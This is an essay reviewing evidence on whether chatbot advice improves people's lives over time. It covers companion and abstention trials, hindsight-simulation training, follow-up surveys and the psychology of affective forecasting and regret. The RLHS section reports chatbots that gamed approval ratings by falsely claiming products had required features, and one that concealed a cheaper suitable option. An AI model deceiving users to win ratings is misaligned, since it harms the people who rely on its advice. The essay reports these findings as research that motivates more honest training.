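In a smaller trial, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) had 183 people either chat with Replika, a chatbot sold as a companion, or play word games for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. They found no overall effect on social health or relationships. Participants who saw the chatbot as more humanlike reported that it affected their relationships more, but the researchers had not assigned anyone to see it that way, so the link may not be causal.

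### Personalisation

A chatbot should presumably advise Ana better if it has information about her savings, her health and what she dislikes about accounting. In the first version of the UK trial, giving the chatbot people's questionnaire answers raised the share who reported following its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. It also raised wellbeing at follow-up by 0.05 (95% interval 0.01 to 0.08). Because the researchers assigned personalisation at random, these differences are better evidence of cause and effect than the gap between people who reported following the advice and those who didn't.

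The two results together are unlikely to mean that following the advice improved people's lives, because personalisation led only about 4 more people in 100 to follow it. If those people accounted for the whole gain in wellbeing, each would have gained about 1.2 on the score, eleven times the ordinary gap between followers and others. If the small gain was not partly luck, personalisation probably had some other effect, such as making a conversation about a painful subject less impersonal. Even with personalisation, people who discussed their problems ended up level with the hobby group.

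Over several days, familiarity seems to affect how people see a chatbot more than personal information does. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people discussed relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes on each of five consecutive days. The chatbot had either a summary of an earlier questionnaire, a memory of the previous sessions, or no personal information. How close people felt to it and how competent and useful they found it changed mainly with repeated use, whichever version they had. The personalised versions did affect what people disclosed and how receptive they were to advice. Talking to the chatbot could also change how willing people said they were to seek advice from humans. All groups used AI every day and the last survey followed the fifth session, so the study cannot show how the participants' relationships fared.

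In the month-long trial, Kirk and colleagues gave some participants a chatbot that remembered earlier conversations, but they found it no more engaging, likeable or helpful than other participants found a chatbot without that memory. The three studies gave chatbots different information for different lengths of time, and only the UK trial measured a gain in wellbeing, which was small. None tested a chatbot that had years of information about someone, which a decision like Ana's might require.

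### Companionship and general use

The longest study was about companionship. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them (37.1%) again after an average of 12 months. People who used the chatbots heavily at the start tended to still do so a year later, and those who were heavy users at the second survey had lower wellbeing. Most of this link was associated with spending less time with other people in person.

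The researchers did not assign anyone to use the service, and they measured later chatbot use, time with others and wellbeing in the same survey, so loneliness may have led to the chatbot use. Heavy use at the start did not directly predict lower wellbeing a year later once the researchers adjusted for earlier wellbeing and later use. Nearly two-thirds of the original group dropped out, and it is hard to know whether people who had been helped, or harmed, were more likely to do so.

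An experiment that takes AI away from regular users gives clearer evidence about cause. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, mostly for practical tasks. Software blocked more than thirty AI assistants for two weeks in one group and for one day in the other. Compared with the one-day group, the two-week group became less lonely, by 0.10 standard deviations, and saw more people in person. Some said they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues things they would otherwise have asked a chatbot. The two-week group's emotional state and broader psychological wellbeing did not change significantly.

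Two weeks after the block ended, 442 participants answered another survey. The difference in loneliness remained, at 0.16. The two-week group now also felt more competent and more in control of their lives, by 0.18 each, though neither difference had been significant when the block ended. If these late differences are real, a study that stopped at the end of the block would have missed them. They may partly reflect who answered, since almost three in ten participants did not respond. The block also covered every use of AI, from writing emails to confiding, so the experiment provides little evidence about the effect of advice alone.

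By contrast, *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (Cachia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found some benefits from a wellbeing app called Flourish. In the trial, 486 students at three US colleges either used the app for six weeks or joined a waiting list. The app's chatbot asks about the user's mood and suggests activities such as keeping a journal or paying someone a compliment. By the sixth week, app users reported more positive feelings than students on the waiting list, by about a third of a standard deviation, and their loneliness had fallen slightly faster. Depression, anxiety, stress and academic confidence did not change significantly.

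Two of the six researchers work for the company that makes Flourish and sit on its board, and a third advises it and owns shares. The three who handled recruitment and data collection declared no conflict of interest. The waiting list is a weaker control than the hobby conversations in the UK trial, because students who receive a new app may expect to feel better and therefore report that they do. The result is still compatible with the abstention experiment, since Flourish encourages people to do things with others, whereas people using a general chatbot may not need to ask anyone else.

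### Learning and health

Schools can check whether help did any good more easily than most other settings can, because they can give students an exam. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment with nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school. During four mathematics sessions, students practised with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, with a version that gave hints instead of answers, or with only their notes and textbook. The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and the hint version by 127%. On a subsequent exam without computers, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practised with only notes and a textbook, while students who had used the hint version did about as well as the textbook group.

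Students who had used the ordinary chatbot did not think they had learned less, so their approval would have been a poor guide to what they had gained, even though they took the exam in the same session as the practice. The result concerns help with exercises, and an exam an hour later can't show whether a student should take mathematics at all.

Health outcomes can also be measured without relying on people's opinions. *Bloom* (2025) was a four-week trial of a language model that coached people to exercise. Users of the coach made more varied and personal plans than the control group and improved more on survey measures of mindset. The surveys alone would have made the coach look successful, but data from wearable devices showed no such advantage. The change in users' daily step count was 692 steps lower than the control group's, a difference too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

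*When LLMs Can't Help* (2025) describes a longer trial, in which people used a nutrition chatbot for seven weeks and reported their emotional wellbeing every week. Researchers running a trial this long have to deal with interruptions that a single session avoids. In this one, the chatbot temporarily lost access to participants' food records, and the team had to retrain its counselling model.

Leaving aside companionship and general use, these are the longest follow-ups among the studies for each kind of decision:

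| Domain | Longest follow-up | Outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Careers | About three weeks (Luettgau and colleagues; Ibrahim and colleagues) | Wellbeing; satisfaction with social life |
| Relationships | About three weeks (the same two trials) | Wellbeing; satisfaction with social life |
| Education | Six weeks (Cachia and colleagues); the same session for exam results (Bastani and colleagues) | Confidence in one's studies; mathematics scores |
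| Health | Seven weeks (*When LLMs Can't Help*) | Emotional wellbeing |

The six weeks for education come from a wellbeing app whose users happened to be students, not from advice about what or where to study. For careers, three weeks is long enough for people to rewrite a CV but seldom enough to find a job, let alone learn whether it suits them. Neither trial reports whether anyone found better work.

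## Feedback given after the consequences are seen

A developer can simulate how nursing turns out for Ana and show a judge the result before the judge rates the advice, rather than wait years for the real outcome. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, call this reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. It is meant to stop chatbots from earning high ratings by raising people's hopes, and it worked well in a shopping experiment. Whether it would work for a career depends mostly on how accurately a model can simulate years of someone's life.

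### How hindsight simulation works

Advice helps Ana only through what happens to her afterwards. Liang and colleagues therefore define her utility as the sum of the rewards that follow the conversation, with later rewards counting for less:

U = r_0 + γr_1 + γ²r_2 + … + γ^N r_N

Here r_t measures how good her situation and actions are at step t according to her own preferences, γ is the discount factor, and N is the number of steps after the conversation. Anyone judging the advice today has to use an expected value of U, which depends on whose beliefs are used to set the probabilities.

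The foresight value is the utility Ana expects, given what she believes at the end of the conversation. The hindsight value is the expected utility under a world model, which predicts the consequences of actions. The chatbot's words can change the foresight value just by making Ana more hopeful, but they can change the hindsight value only by changing what she does, because the conversation is not an input to the world model.

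Training then takes five steps:

1. The chatbot answers a question.
2. A real or simulated user reads the answer and decides what to do.
3. The world model, in practice a language model, generates the consequences of that decision.
4. A judge, who may be a person or a model, looks at two such conversations together with their consequences and picks the better one.
5. The developer trains the chatbot on these choices, as in ordinary RLHF.

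Suppose that finishing nursing school is worth +10 to Ana, dropping out is worth −6, and staying in accounting is worth 0. Her true chance of finishing is 0.3, but a glowing reply convinces her that it is 0.9. Retraining then looks to her as if it is worth

0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−6) = 8.4

so she enrols. At her true chance, it is worth

0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × (−6) = −1.2

A plain reply tells her the true chance, and she stays where she is.

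| Reply | What Ana does | Foresight value | Hindsight value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glowing | Retrains | 8.4 | −1.2 |
| Plain | Stays | 0 | 0 |

Immediate feedback rates the glowing reply much higher than the plain one, but hindsight feedback reverses that ranking if the world model's estimate of her chances is roughly right.

### What the proof assumes

Liang and colleagues prove that longer hindsight brings a judge's choices closer to those the judge would make after seeing all the consequences. They assume that rewards have an upper and a lower limit, that γ is below 1, and that the person's preferences stay fixed. They also assume that the judge chooses according to a formula like Bradley and Terry's. Stopping after N steps can then distort the comparison by at most

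γ^(N+1) × (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

Ordinary RLHF is the case where N = 0. For a decision like Ana's, the limit on distortion shrinks slowly as N grows. Suppose each step is a year worth between 0 and 1, and γ is 0.9, so the best possible future is worth 10. The distortion could be as large as 9 with no hindsight, 8.1 after one year and 3.1 after ten. These are worst cases, but simulating only Ana's first year as a student would guarantee very little.

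The proof deals with stopping too early, not with mistakes in the simulation. Liang and colleagues argue separately that although the world model may be wrong, its mistakes do not depend on what the chatbot told the user, so the chatbot gains nothing by misleading the user about the future. This seems right for any single decision. But the chatbot's words also influence which decision Ana makes, and the world model may be more wrong about some options than others.

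### The shopping experiments

The researchers tested the method on chatbots that help people choose a product, a restaurant or an online course. Each scenario had three options, each with a price and eight other features. The chatbot could see these details, but the customer had to ask for them. The customer had one absolute requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying something that lacked the required feature scored −1. A suitable purchase scored up to 1, with higher scores for prices closer to that of the cheapest suitable option.

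Llama 3.1 70B, rather than people, served as the customer, the judge and the world model in training. Most runs used "partial hindsight", in which the customer finds out only about the option they chose. Training Llama 2 7B on immediate judgements in the shopping task raised its average satisfaction rating to 0.97, on a scale from −1 to 1, while true utility fell to −0.71. The chatbot had learned, for instance, to claim falsely that televisions had 8K resolution. With partial hindsight, the rating was 0.41 and true utility was 0.18. The restaurant and course chatbots showed the same pattern. Even when the much weaker Llama 2 7B served as its own world model, true utility in the shopping task reached 0.12.

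Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people online and randomly assigned each to one of two versions of Llama 3 8B. Participants asked about the products, decided whether to buy, and rated the chatbot. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone rated the chatbot again, and buyers could return what they had bought. The researchers counted a return as regret.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
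|---|---|---|
| First rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating in hindsight (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The first ratings were almost the same, although one chatbot served people much worse. This is good evidence against relying on immediate approval, even for simple purchases.

The study is much weaker evidence about life advice, because the "outcome" was a product feature that the researchers revealed straight away. The median participant finished in under five minutes. The researchers also told participants what to want, so there was no doubt about what counted as a good result. Even in the online course task, which sounds closest to Ana's question, the goal was to find a required feature at a good price. Nobody checked whether a student finished the course or found work. The experiments show only that hindsight can discourage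 false statements about facts that somebody could have looked up.

Partial hindsight also failed to reveal a better option that a customer had missed. In one scenario, two dishwashers had the adjustable racks that the customer needed, one at $770 and the other at $950. The chatbot trained with partial hindsight said that only the $950 model had them, and the customer bought it. Such a customer would be satisfied in hindsight, because the racks are adjustable and the customer doesn't find out that the cheaper machine has them too. The same problem matters for larger decisions, since a contented nurse may have missed a better career without knowing it.

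Some of the benefit carried over to other tasks. After training only on shopping, the hindsight version of Llama 3 8B averaged 0.50 on a set of tests for made-up information, compared with 0.44 for the original model and 0.43 for the version trained on immediate feedback. Its sycophancy score improved only slightly, from 0.685 to 0.667.

### Simulating years of a life

To use the method for Ana, a developer would need a world model that can predict how retraining would go for her. In the numerical example, retraining breaks even when her chance of finishing is 0.375. If the world model predicted a chance of 0.5, retraining would have a simulated value of 2, and training the adviser would reward any reply that persuaded her to enrol, including the glowing one.

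More options make this worse. Suppose ten careers are all worth 0 to Ana, and the world model's estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 2. The career that looks best will have an estimated value of about 3 on average, and a chatbot trained on the estimates will learn to steer her towards it. This is another example of Goodhart's law, caused here by the world model's errors instead of the user's hopes.

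There are still few tests of such simulations. *RLHS* includes a check of whether Llama 3.1 70B behaves like real customers. In all ten scenarios, it agreed with the majority of 30 people about which of two shops was better, and its actions matched people's 95% of the time. But simulating a shopper for five minutes is a modest task. *Beyond Reactive Safety* (2025) tests a simulator of longer-range consequences on Volkswagen's emissions scandal. The researchers gave a model a question like one a manager might have asked beforehand. The model at first went along with the plan to cheat the emissions tests, but warned of legal and reputational damage when given the simulated consequences. This is a single case, and the model may have drawn on what it learned about the scandal in training, even though the researchers removed the date and the names.

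*Augur* (2026) reports a stricter test, on reactions to product and policy changes. Four models judged 50 cases twice, once from the title of the decision alone and once with a simulation of how people would react. The simulation did not raise accuracy by an average of at least 6 percentage points, the threshold set in advance for counting it as helpful. It helped most with the cases the models found hardest to judge from the title, which is mildly encouraging for life decisions.

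Simulated people may also resemble the simulator more than the person they stand for. A simulated Ana, for example, might pass her pharmacology exams because the model could pass them. In *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026), language models played students who held a particular mistaken belief. After receiving feedback, they dropped the belief and solved the problem about as readily when the feedback addressed a different mistake as when it addressed their own. Better problem-solving made the simulations less faithful, so stronger models will not necessarily simulate people better.

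Using the same model as adviser and simulator creates a related danger. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) describes a model that initially predicted the hazards of a robot's pushes with an error of 2.4 percentage points. Further training on pairwise preferences moved between 33 and 43 percentage points of probability onto outcomes that never occurred, while training on the actual outcomes moved no more than 1.4 points. Nobody has shown that the same happens when a model predicts life stories, but if it does, developers should train the simulator on what happens to people and not on judgements about which answers people like.

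Even a simulator with accurate facts has to choose which ones to include. Whether a television has 8K resolution is easy to state, but ten years of nursing have to fit into a page or so. Dwelling on salary and promotion makes a different kind of life look good than dwelling on grateful patients does. The judge then has to imagine what such a life would be like, which brings back some of the guesswork that hindsight was supposed to remove. If the judge is also a language model, it may favor the same kind of life as the simulator without anyone in the process noticing.

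Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture long processes with many stages, and that people differ in how they value the same result. They suggest simulations that adapt to the situation and the individual. A developer can check such a simulation only if there is something real to compare it with. *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (2026), for example, describes a method that improves simulated chatbot users by comparing their conversations with real ones and revising the description of the user. In Ana's case, a developer would have to wait ten years for a real outcome to compare with the simulation.

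### Training on real consequences

AI agents that carry out tasks can already learn from real consequences, because these usually arrive quickly. In *Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters* (2026), an agent takes an action, and a "hindsight teacher" that has seen the result reassesses the action. Training then moves the agent's choices towards the teacher's, so that the agent acts better without seeing results in advance.

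When consequences take longer, it helps to be able to rerun the same situation with different decisions. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (2026) uses a simulated business in which decisions, such as those about stock, pay off later. The researchers could restore the business to its exact state on a given morning and run four different continuations with the same random events, so any difference in the results came from the decisions. They could see what would have happened under other decisions only because the business is a computer program.

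*Future-as-Label* (2026) comes closer to what a world model for Ana would need. It describes training a language model to forecast real events and rewarding it after they happen. This made the model's forecasts considerably more accurate and better calibrated. The method works when the outcome is objective and somebody records it. A developer could use it to better forecast how many people with Ana's background finish nursing school, or what nurses will earn in five years. These improved forecasts would make hindsight simulation more trustworthy, but they would not show how much those outcomes will matter to her.

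### Asking people later

Instead of simulating outcomes, researchers can ask people what happened. Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, tried this with a browser extension called BITE. When someone consults a chatbot about a topic such as travel, shopping or job applications, BITE asks for a rating. If an email on a similar topic, such as a booking confirmation, later arrives in the person's Gmail account, BITE shows them the old conversation and asks whether they would now rate it differently.

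Eight people used BITE for two weeks. Of their 182 conversations, 71 received both ratings, on average 44 hours apart. Participants changed their trust rating in 40 cases and lowered it in 32 of them. One participant had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy based on what ChatGPT said, then learned that the policy was no longer in force. Of the five qualities rated, only trust showed a statistically significant change (p = 0.045), which is weak evidence with so few people and several tests. Homework accounted for 69% of the conversations, and few were about careers or relationships. Gebreegziabher and colleagues note that two weeks is too short for career decisions. They also cannot tell whether the later ratings were more accurate or reflected hindsight bias, the tendency to believe after an event that one could have predicted it.

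Over longer periods, many people would never report back. Sharma and colleagues found signs in 0.018% of Claude conversations that someone had acted against their own values, but they consider this a lower bound because people who regret following advice may not return to say so. Missing replies do more harm when they depend on the outcome. Suppose many people with Ana's chances retrain, and half of those who finish answer a survey, compared with a tenth of those who drop out. About 68% of the replies would then come from people who finished, although only 30% of students finished. Retraining would appear to be worth 4.9 instead of −1.2, and a model trained on the replies would recommend it.

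The results would also arrive late. Denton and colleagues point out that evidence about long-term effects usually appears after a model's development and rarely influences the training data or objectives. Methods such as diaries and repeated surveys are hard to scale up. Old results can still be useful, however. If people who received exaggerated estimates of their chances later dropped out more often, a developer could use that finding to train a new reward model, even after retiring the chatbot that gave the estimates. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, recommend repeating the same wellbeing evaluations after every major update, which would show whether a new model still behaves like the older one that the long-term results describe.

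Anderson and colleagues also suggest training a model to predict the eventual outcome from an unfinished conversation, so that the chatbot gets feedback sooner. This resembles how the backgammon program learns to value positions before the game ends. Another option, which takes more resources, is to compare whole conversations by whether people ended up with less regret or greater clarity. Both approaches need some real outcomes to learn from, so they reduce follow-up but don't eliminate it.

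Privacy is a further obstacle. To connect Ana's life at 44 with advice she received at 34, a developer has to keep a record of the conversation and a way to contact her for ten years. Privacy restrictions also limited Sharma and colleagues to studying single transcripts. BITE keeps browsing history on the user's computer and asks permission to share only the period between the conversation and the email. Three of the eight participants still wanted finer control, such as approving individual web pages. Anderson and colleagues accept that large-scale follow-up could encourage surveillance, and propose that it be voluntary and collect as little data as possible. That would protect privacy, but volunteers may differ from everyone else, which would add to the bias from missing replies.

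Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) still think the effort is worthwhile. In *Long-term Measurements*, they argue that alignment methods should include measurements of how users change over time, so that developers can detect harmful effects as they emerge.

### Two meanings of regret

Regret seems a natural thing to ask about in a follow-up, but the word has two meanings in this research. Felt regret is the painful wish to have chosen differently. Some of the Claude users whom Sharma and colleagues studied expressed it in words such as "I should have listened to my own intuition". In Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, regret is instead a measure of how far a series of decisions falls short of the best ones available:

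regret = sum over all steps of [V*(s) − Q*(s, a)]

V*(s) is the total reward that someone in situation s can expect if they make the best possible decisions from then on. Q*(s, a) is the total they can expect if they first take action a and then make the best possible decisions. The best action therefore has a regret of 0, however it turns out.

With a 0.3 chance of finishing, retraining is worth −1.2 to Ana and staying is worth 0, so staying is her best option. Retraining has a technical regret of 1.2 even if she is lucky, finishes and never feels regret. If her chance were 0.4, retraining would be worth +0.4 and its technical regret would be 0. But she would still be more likely to drop out than finish, and might then bitterly regret the right decision.

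This difference can affect hindsight training. At a chance of 0.4, a reply that leads Ana to retrain would produce the worse outcome in six simulations out of ten. A judge who sees one outcome of each reply at a time and picks the better one would reject the reply in those six cases. These choices do not record how much better one outcome was, so the reward model would learn to prefer the reply that keeps her in accounting, although retraining is better on average. Showing the judge many simulated outcomes at once would reduce this problem.

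Knox and colleagues criticise the usual assumption that judges prefer whichever sequence of events contains more reward, because it can favour bad decisions that turn out well by luck, such as buying a winning lottery ticket. In a simple computer task, their measure of regret predicted people's choices better, and the reward functions learned with it led to better behaviour. But luck played no part in that task, so the result does not show how people judge a gamble. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either the decision or the outcome, depending on their training and how they are asked. A follow-up survey could therefore ask Ana separately whether she is glad she became a nurse and whether the chatbot described her chances fairly. Whether she is glad depends partly on luck, but she can check the description of her chances against the old conversation and the school's completion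 rates.

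## Predicted, experienced and remembered value

Researchers could ask Ana about the next ten years of her life at three stages. Before she decides, she can say how good she expects the years to be, which gives their predicted value. During the years, she could rate how she feels at that moment several times a day, prompted by an app on her phone. The average of those ratings is the experienced value, or how good or bad the years are as she lives them. At 44, she can look back and rate the years as a whole, which gives their remembered value.

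These values can disagree about the same ten years. Here are some invented figures on a scale from 0 to 10. (Nobody could fill in both columns for real, since Ana lives only one of the two lives.)

| | Retraining as a nurse | Staying in accounting |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted value | 9 | 4 |
| Experienced value | 5.5 | 6 |
| Remembered value | 7 | 6 |

An adviser that aimed at predicted value would strongly recommend retraining. One that aimed at experienced value would lean towards accounting, and one that aimed at remembered value would recommend retraining, but by a much smaller margin. Immediate approval depends mainly on predicted value, and ratings from a later follow-up depend mainly on remembered value, so neither measures how the years felt at the time.

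### Predicting feelings

Psychologists call a prediction of one's own feelings an affective forecast. People usually know which of two events they would enjoy more. Their main error is to overestimate how strongly and for how long an event will affect them, a tendency known as the impact bias.

*Immune Neglect* (Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues, 1998) compared forecasts of happiness with reports of it on a scale from 1 to 7. In one study, students who had never been through a break-up predicted how happy they would be two months after one, and students who had recently had one reported how happy they were. In another, assistant professors at the University of Texas predicted how happy they would be after winning or being refused tenure (a permanent post), and former assistant professors reported how happy they were. In a third, voters leaving the polling station predicted their later happiness,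 then reported it by telephone a month later.

| Event | Predicted happiness | Reported happiness |
|---|---|---|
| Break-up, within two months | 3.89 | 5.42 |
| New relationship, within six months | 5.79 | 5.91 |
| Tenure refused, years 1 to 5 | 3.42 | 4.71 |
| Tenure refused, years 6 to 10 | 4.97 | 5.23 |
| Tenure granted, years 1 to 5 | 5.90 | 5.24 |
| Tenure granted, years 6 to 10 | 5.65 | 5.82 |
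| Preferred candidate lost, one month | 4.07 | 5.33 |

The errors were largest for bad events in the fairly near future. For years 6 to 10, the professors' forecasts were about right whichever way the tenure decision had gone, which is encouraging for career advisers. But only 13 people had been denied tenure that long ago, and only seven more recently, so the study could easily have missed a moderate error. The forecasts and reports in the first two studies also came from different people, and the students who had been through a break-up may include many who take break-ups lightly. The election study avoids this problem by following the same voters, but the researchers reached only 25 of the 57.

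Gilbert and colleagues discuss several causes, two of which matter most here. One is focalism, the habit of thinking about the event and forgetting what else will be going on. When Ana imagines being a nurse, she pictures the ward and leaves out the laundry, the commute and her sister's phone calls, which will take up much of her attention in either career. The other is immune neglect. When people make forecasts, they overlook their many ways of making the best of a bad result, such as deciding that they never really wanted the job. In one experiment, students received unflattering feedback about their personality from either a computer program or a team of skilled clinicians. A computer's opinion is easier to dismiss, but students asked to predict their reactions didn't allow for that.

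Immune neglect should distort only forecasts of bad events. In the first three studies, the overestimate was far larger for bad events (an average correlation of about 0.4) than for good ones (0.12 at most). If this applies to Ana, her fear of failing nursing school is probably a worse guide than her hopes of passing.

Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012), in *Accuracy and artifact*, argued that part of the bias comes from how researchers word the question. A student asked "how happy would you be in general, two months after a break-up?" may think the question is about the break-up and report how sad it would make them. The researchers then compare this answer with how other people feel about life in general. Levine and colleagues held that people predict the intensity of their feelings about an event quite accurately. Wilson and Gilbert (2013), in *The impact bias is alive and well*, replied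 that the critics had left out many studies that contradict them and miscoded some of those they included. *Using emotion to guide decisions* (2023) supports Levine and colleagues on the narrower point that people forecast feelings about an event better than feelings in general.

Even if the critics are right, Ana may correctly predict that she will feel proud whenever she thinks about being a nurse, but not know how often she will think about it. She needs to know both to choose between two lives. Gilbert and colleagues had made a similar point in 1998, when they argued that people really do neglect how rarely an event will come to mind, and that this is not just an effect of the questionnaire. An adviser could trust Ana's account of what she would be proud of or dread, and add a description of a nurse's ordinary day.

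### Life with a disability

The same error can affect medical decisions. Healthy people usually expect life with a disability to be worse than people who have one say it is. Gilbert and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that even paralysis or a cancer diagnosis affects long-term happiness less than one might expect. Focalism is one explanation. According to *Self vs. Other in Affective Forecasting*, people who imagine a serious illness concentrate on the fear and suffering, and overlook treatment, support from others and unrelated good things such as a fulfilling career.

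The gap between predicted and experienced value can change a decision. Suppose a healthy person rates their life at 8 and expects a disability to reduce it to 4, while people with the disability rate their lives at 7. An operation would prevent the disability but might be fatal. If death counts as 0 and value is proportional to the rating, the operation is worth having at a risk of death of up to 50% on the healthy person's forecast, but only up to 12.5% on the patients' ratings.

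Patients' ratings also need interpretation. Someone who rates their life a 7 may mean that it is good for a person in their condition, so part of the gap may come from how people use the scale. Adaptation may explain another part, though long-running surveys show that people adapt to some things more than others. Happier Lives Institute's *Affective forecasting* identifies mental illness and chronic pain as the problems whose severity people are most likely to underestimate, because they are hard to imagine and people do not get used to them. An adviser that told every patient "you will adapt better than you think" would therefore mislead some of those facing the worst conditions.

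### The peak-end rule

Memory also introduces errors. According to the peak-end rule, people judge a past experience mostly by its most intense moment and its end. They give little weight to how long it lasted, which psychologists call duration neglect.

Suppose a patient rates the pain of a procedure once a minute, as 2, 5 and 8. The total is 15. If the doctor continues for another minute with a milder pain of 4, the total rises to 19. But a memory that simply averages the peak and the end gives

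(8 + 8) / 2 = 8 for the short procedure

(8 + 4) / 2 = 6 for the long one

The patient has suffered more and remembers the experience as less bad.

*When More Pain is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues, 1993) describes an early experiment in which people watched short films, ranging from penguins at play to an amputation. Each film had two versions, one three times as long as the other. A weighted average of people's peak and final ratings predicted their overall judgements well, and length made no separate difference. Redelmeier and Kahneman (1996) found much the same among hospital patients. The pain patients remembered was closely related to their pain at the worst moment and in the last three minutes, and they did not remember long procedures as especially bad.

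Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003), in *Memories of colonoscopy*, then tested whether changing the ending would change the memory. They randomly assigned 682 patients to an ordinary colonoscopy or to one in which the doctor left the tip of the instrument in the rectum for up to three minutes before taking it out, which was uncomfortable but hurt less than what had gone before. The patients reported their pain every minute. Those who had the longer procedure reported less pain at the end (1.7 against 2.5 out of 10) and afterwards rated the total discomfort lower (4.4 against 4.9).

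The trial is good evidence that endings affect memory, but the effect was modest. The longer procedure lasted only about a minute more on average. Multiplying each group's average pain by its average duration gives almost the same total for both, so these patients did not clearly suffer more in exchange for a better memory. Average pain during the procedure correlated more strongly with the later rating (0.56) than peak pain (0.44) or pain in the final minutes (0.33) did, and duration hardly correlated with it (0.10).

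Over about the next five years, 53% of the patients who had the longer procedure and 48% of the others came back for another colonoscopy. The difference was statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for patients' medical history, reasons for the test and test results. If the difference is real, a few extra minutes of mild discomfort could help some people go back for a test that catches cancer early. Even an adviser that counted only experienced value would then have reason to consider memories, because people act on them.

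### Longer periods

Findings about half an hour in a hospital may not apply to ten years of work. *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?* (Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues, 2022) combined 174 results and found a strong correlation (0.58) between peak-end scores and overall judgements. The effect of duration was close to zero. But a simple average of the whole experience predicted judgements about equally well. An experience with a high peak usually has a high average too, so the strong correlation does not by itself show that people give the peak too much weight.

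In *If you were happy and you know it, clap your hands!*, Scharbert, Utesch and colleagues (2025) tested whether peaks and ends influence how people remember their feelings, beyond the effect of the average. Across four samples, 1,889 people reported their feelings four or five times a day for four weeks and then looked back on how they had felt. Peaks and ends did have an additional effect on these later judgements. The size of the effect depended on the wording of the question, and the best or worst week and the last week mattered more than single moments. A developer who runs follow-up surveys could therefore reduce this distortion somewhat by testing different questions.

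People remember ordinary days quite accurately. Neubauer and colleagues (2020), in *How was your day?*, found that ratings at the end of a day largely agreed with ratings made during it, but gave slightly more weight to the worst and the most recent bad feelings. The influence of peaks and ends also seems to fade with time. *From Experience to Memory* describes a study of holidays in which peaks and ends predicted people's memories the next day and three weeks later, but not after seven weeks. *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* explains that later judgements rely less on particular moments and more on general knowledge about that kind of event.

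People may not give even the end of an experience extra weight merely because it comes last. Tully and Meyvis (2016), in *Questioning the End Effect*, reproduced the usual findings but concluded that other processes caused them.

Nobody has tested the rule on a decade of moment-by-moment ratings. When Ana is 44, her view of her student years will probably depend less on her best and worst shifts than on a general belief, such as "training was hard, but it made me who I am." That belief may be reasonable, but it would be a poor substitute for a record of how she felt at 36.

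### Defending old choices

People also revise their opinions to fit what they are stuck with. In the Texas election study, supporters of the losing candidate, Ann Richards, rated the winner, George W. Bush, 2.93 on a seven-point scale on polling day and 3.60 a month later, a change they had not expected. Bush had not yet taken office, so his performance as governor could not explain it.

Something similar can happen with a person's own decisions. *Investigating the conditional effects of action versus inaction decisions on regret* (2026) proposes that when people make an active choice for a good reason and then meet an early setback, such as a loss on an investment that could still recover, they justify the choice to themselves and come to see it more favourably. If Ana spends her first year of training exhausted and short of money, she might well tell a follow-up survey that she is surer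 than ever. The developer would then record a success at a time when her experienced value was low.

### Short-term and long-term regret

In 1994 Thomas Gilovich and Victoria Medvec reported that regret changes over time, which means that when a developer asks about it can affect the answer. They asked 32 people at bus stops and laundromats in Ithaca, New York, to think of the thing they most regretted doing and the thing they most regretted not doing, both in the past week and in their whole lives, and to say which troubled them more. The answers were almost evenly split for the past week, but 84% chose the thing they had not done when considering their whole lives.

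This famous result came from only 32 people. *A very public replication of the temporal pattern to people's regrets* (Richardson and Gilovich, 2023) repeated the study with 2,600 visitors to a science museum in Chicago. Of those asked about the last few days, 58% regretted an action more than an inaction, compared with 51% of those asked about their whole lives. The shift was in the expected direction but much smaller than in the original study, and neither group had a majority who regretted inaction more. Richardson and Gilovich suggest that many visitors may have been children, for whom "life to this point" is short.

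In 2022, Siu Kit Yeung and Gilad Feldman repeated four of the 1994 studies. According to FORRT's *The temporal pattern to the experience of regret*, an entry in a database of replications, three showed the pattern with weaker effects. The exception was the study of people's own regrets, which is the closest to what a follow-up survey would ask.

One kind of regret can also be more common than another without being more painful. Towers, Williams and colleagues (2016), in *What Makes for the Most Intense Regrets?*, asked 500 New Zealanders about the greatest regret of their lives, which dated back 22 years on average. Slightly more than half (54%) were about something the person had not done, but regrets about actions were a little more intense. The best predictor of intensity was whether the decision had broken one of the person's own rules for living. *Investigating the content and correlates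 of undergraduate students' academic regrets* (2025) likewise found that, in a large university computing course, regrets about things left undone were slightly milder. Choosing the wrong class, programme or school was among the students' three most common regrets.

Daniel Kahneman suspected that old regrets about inaction are mostly wistful and do people little harm. Gilovich and Medvec disagreed, so the three ran studies together. In *Varieties of regret*, they found that regrets about actions mainly bring "hot" emotions such as anger, while regrets about inaction can involve both wistfulness and despair.

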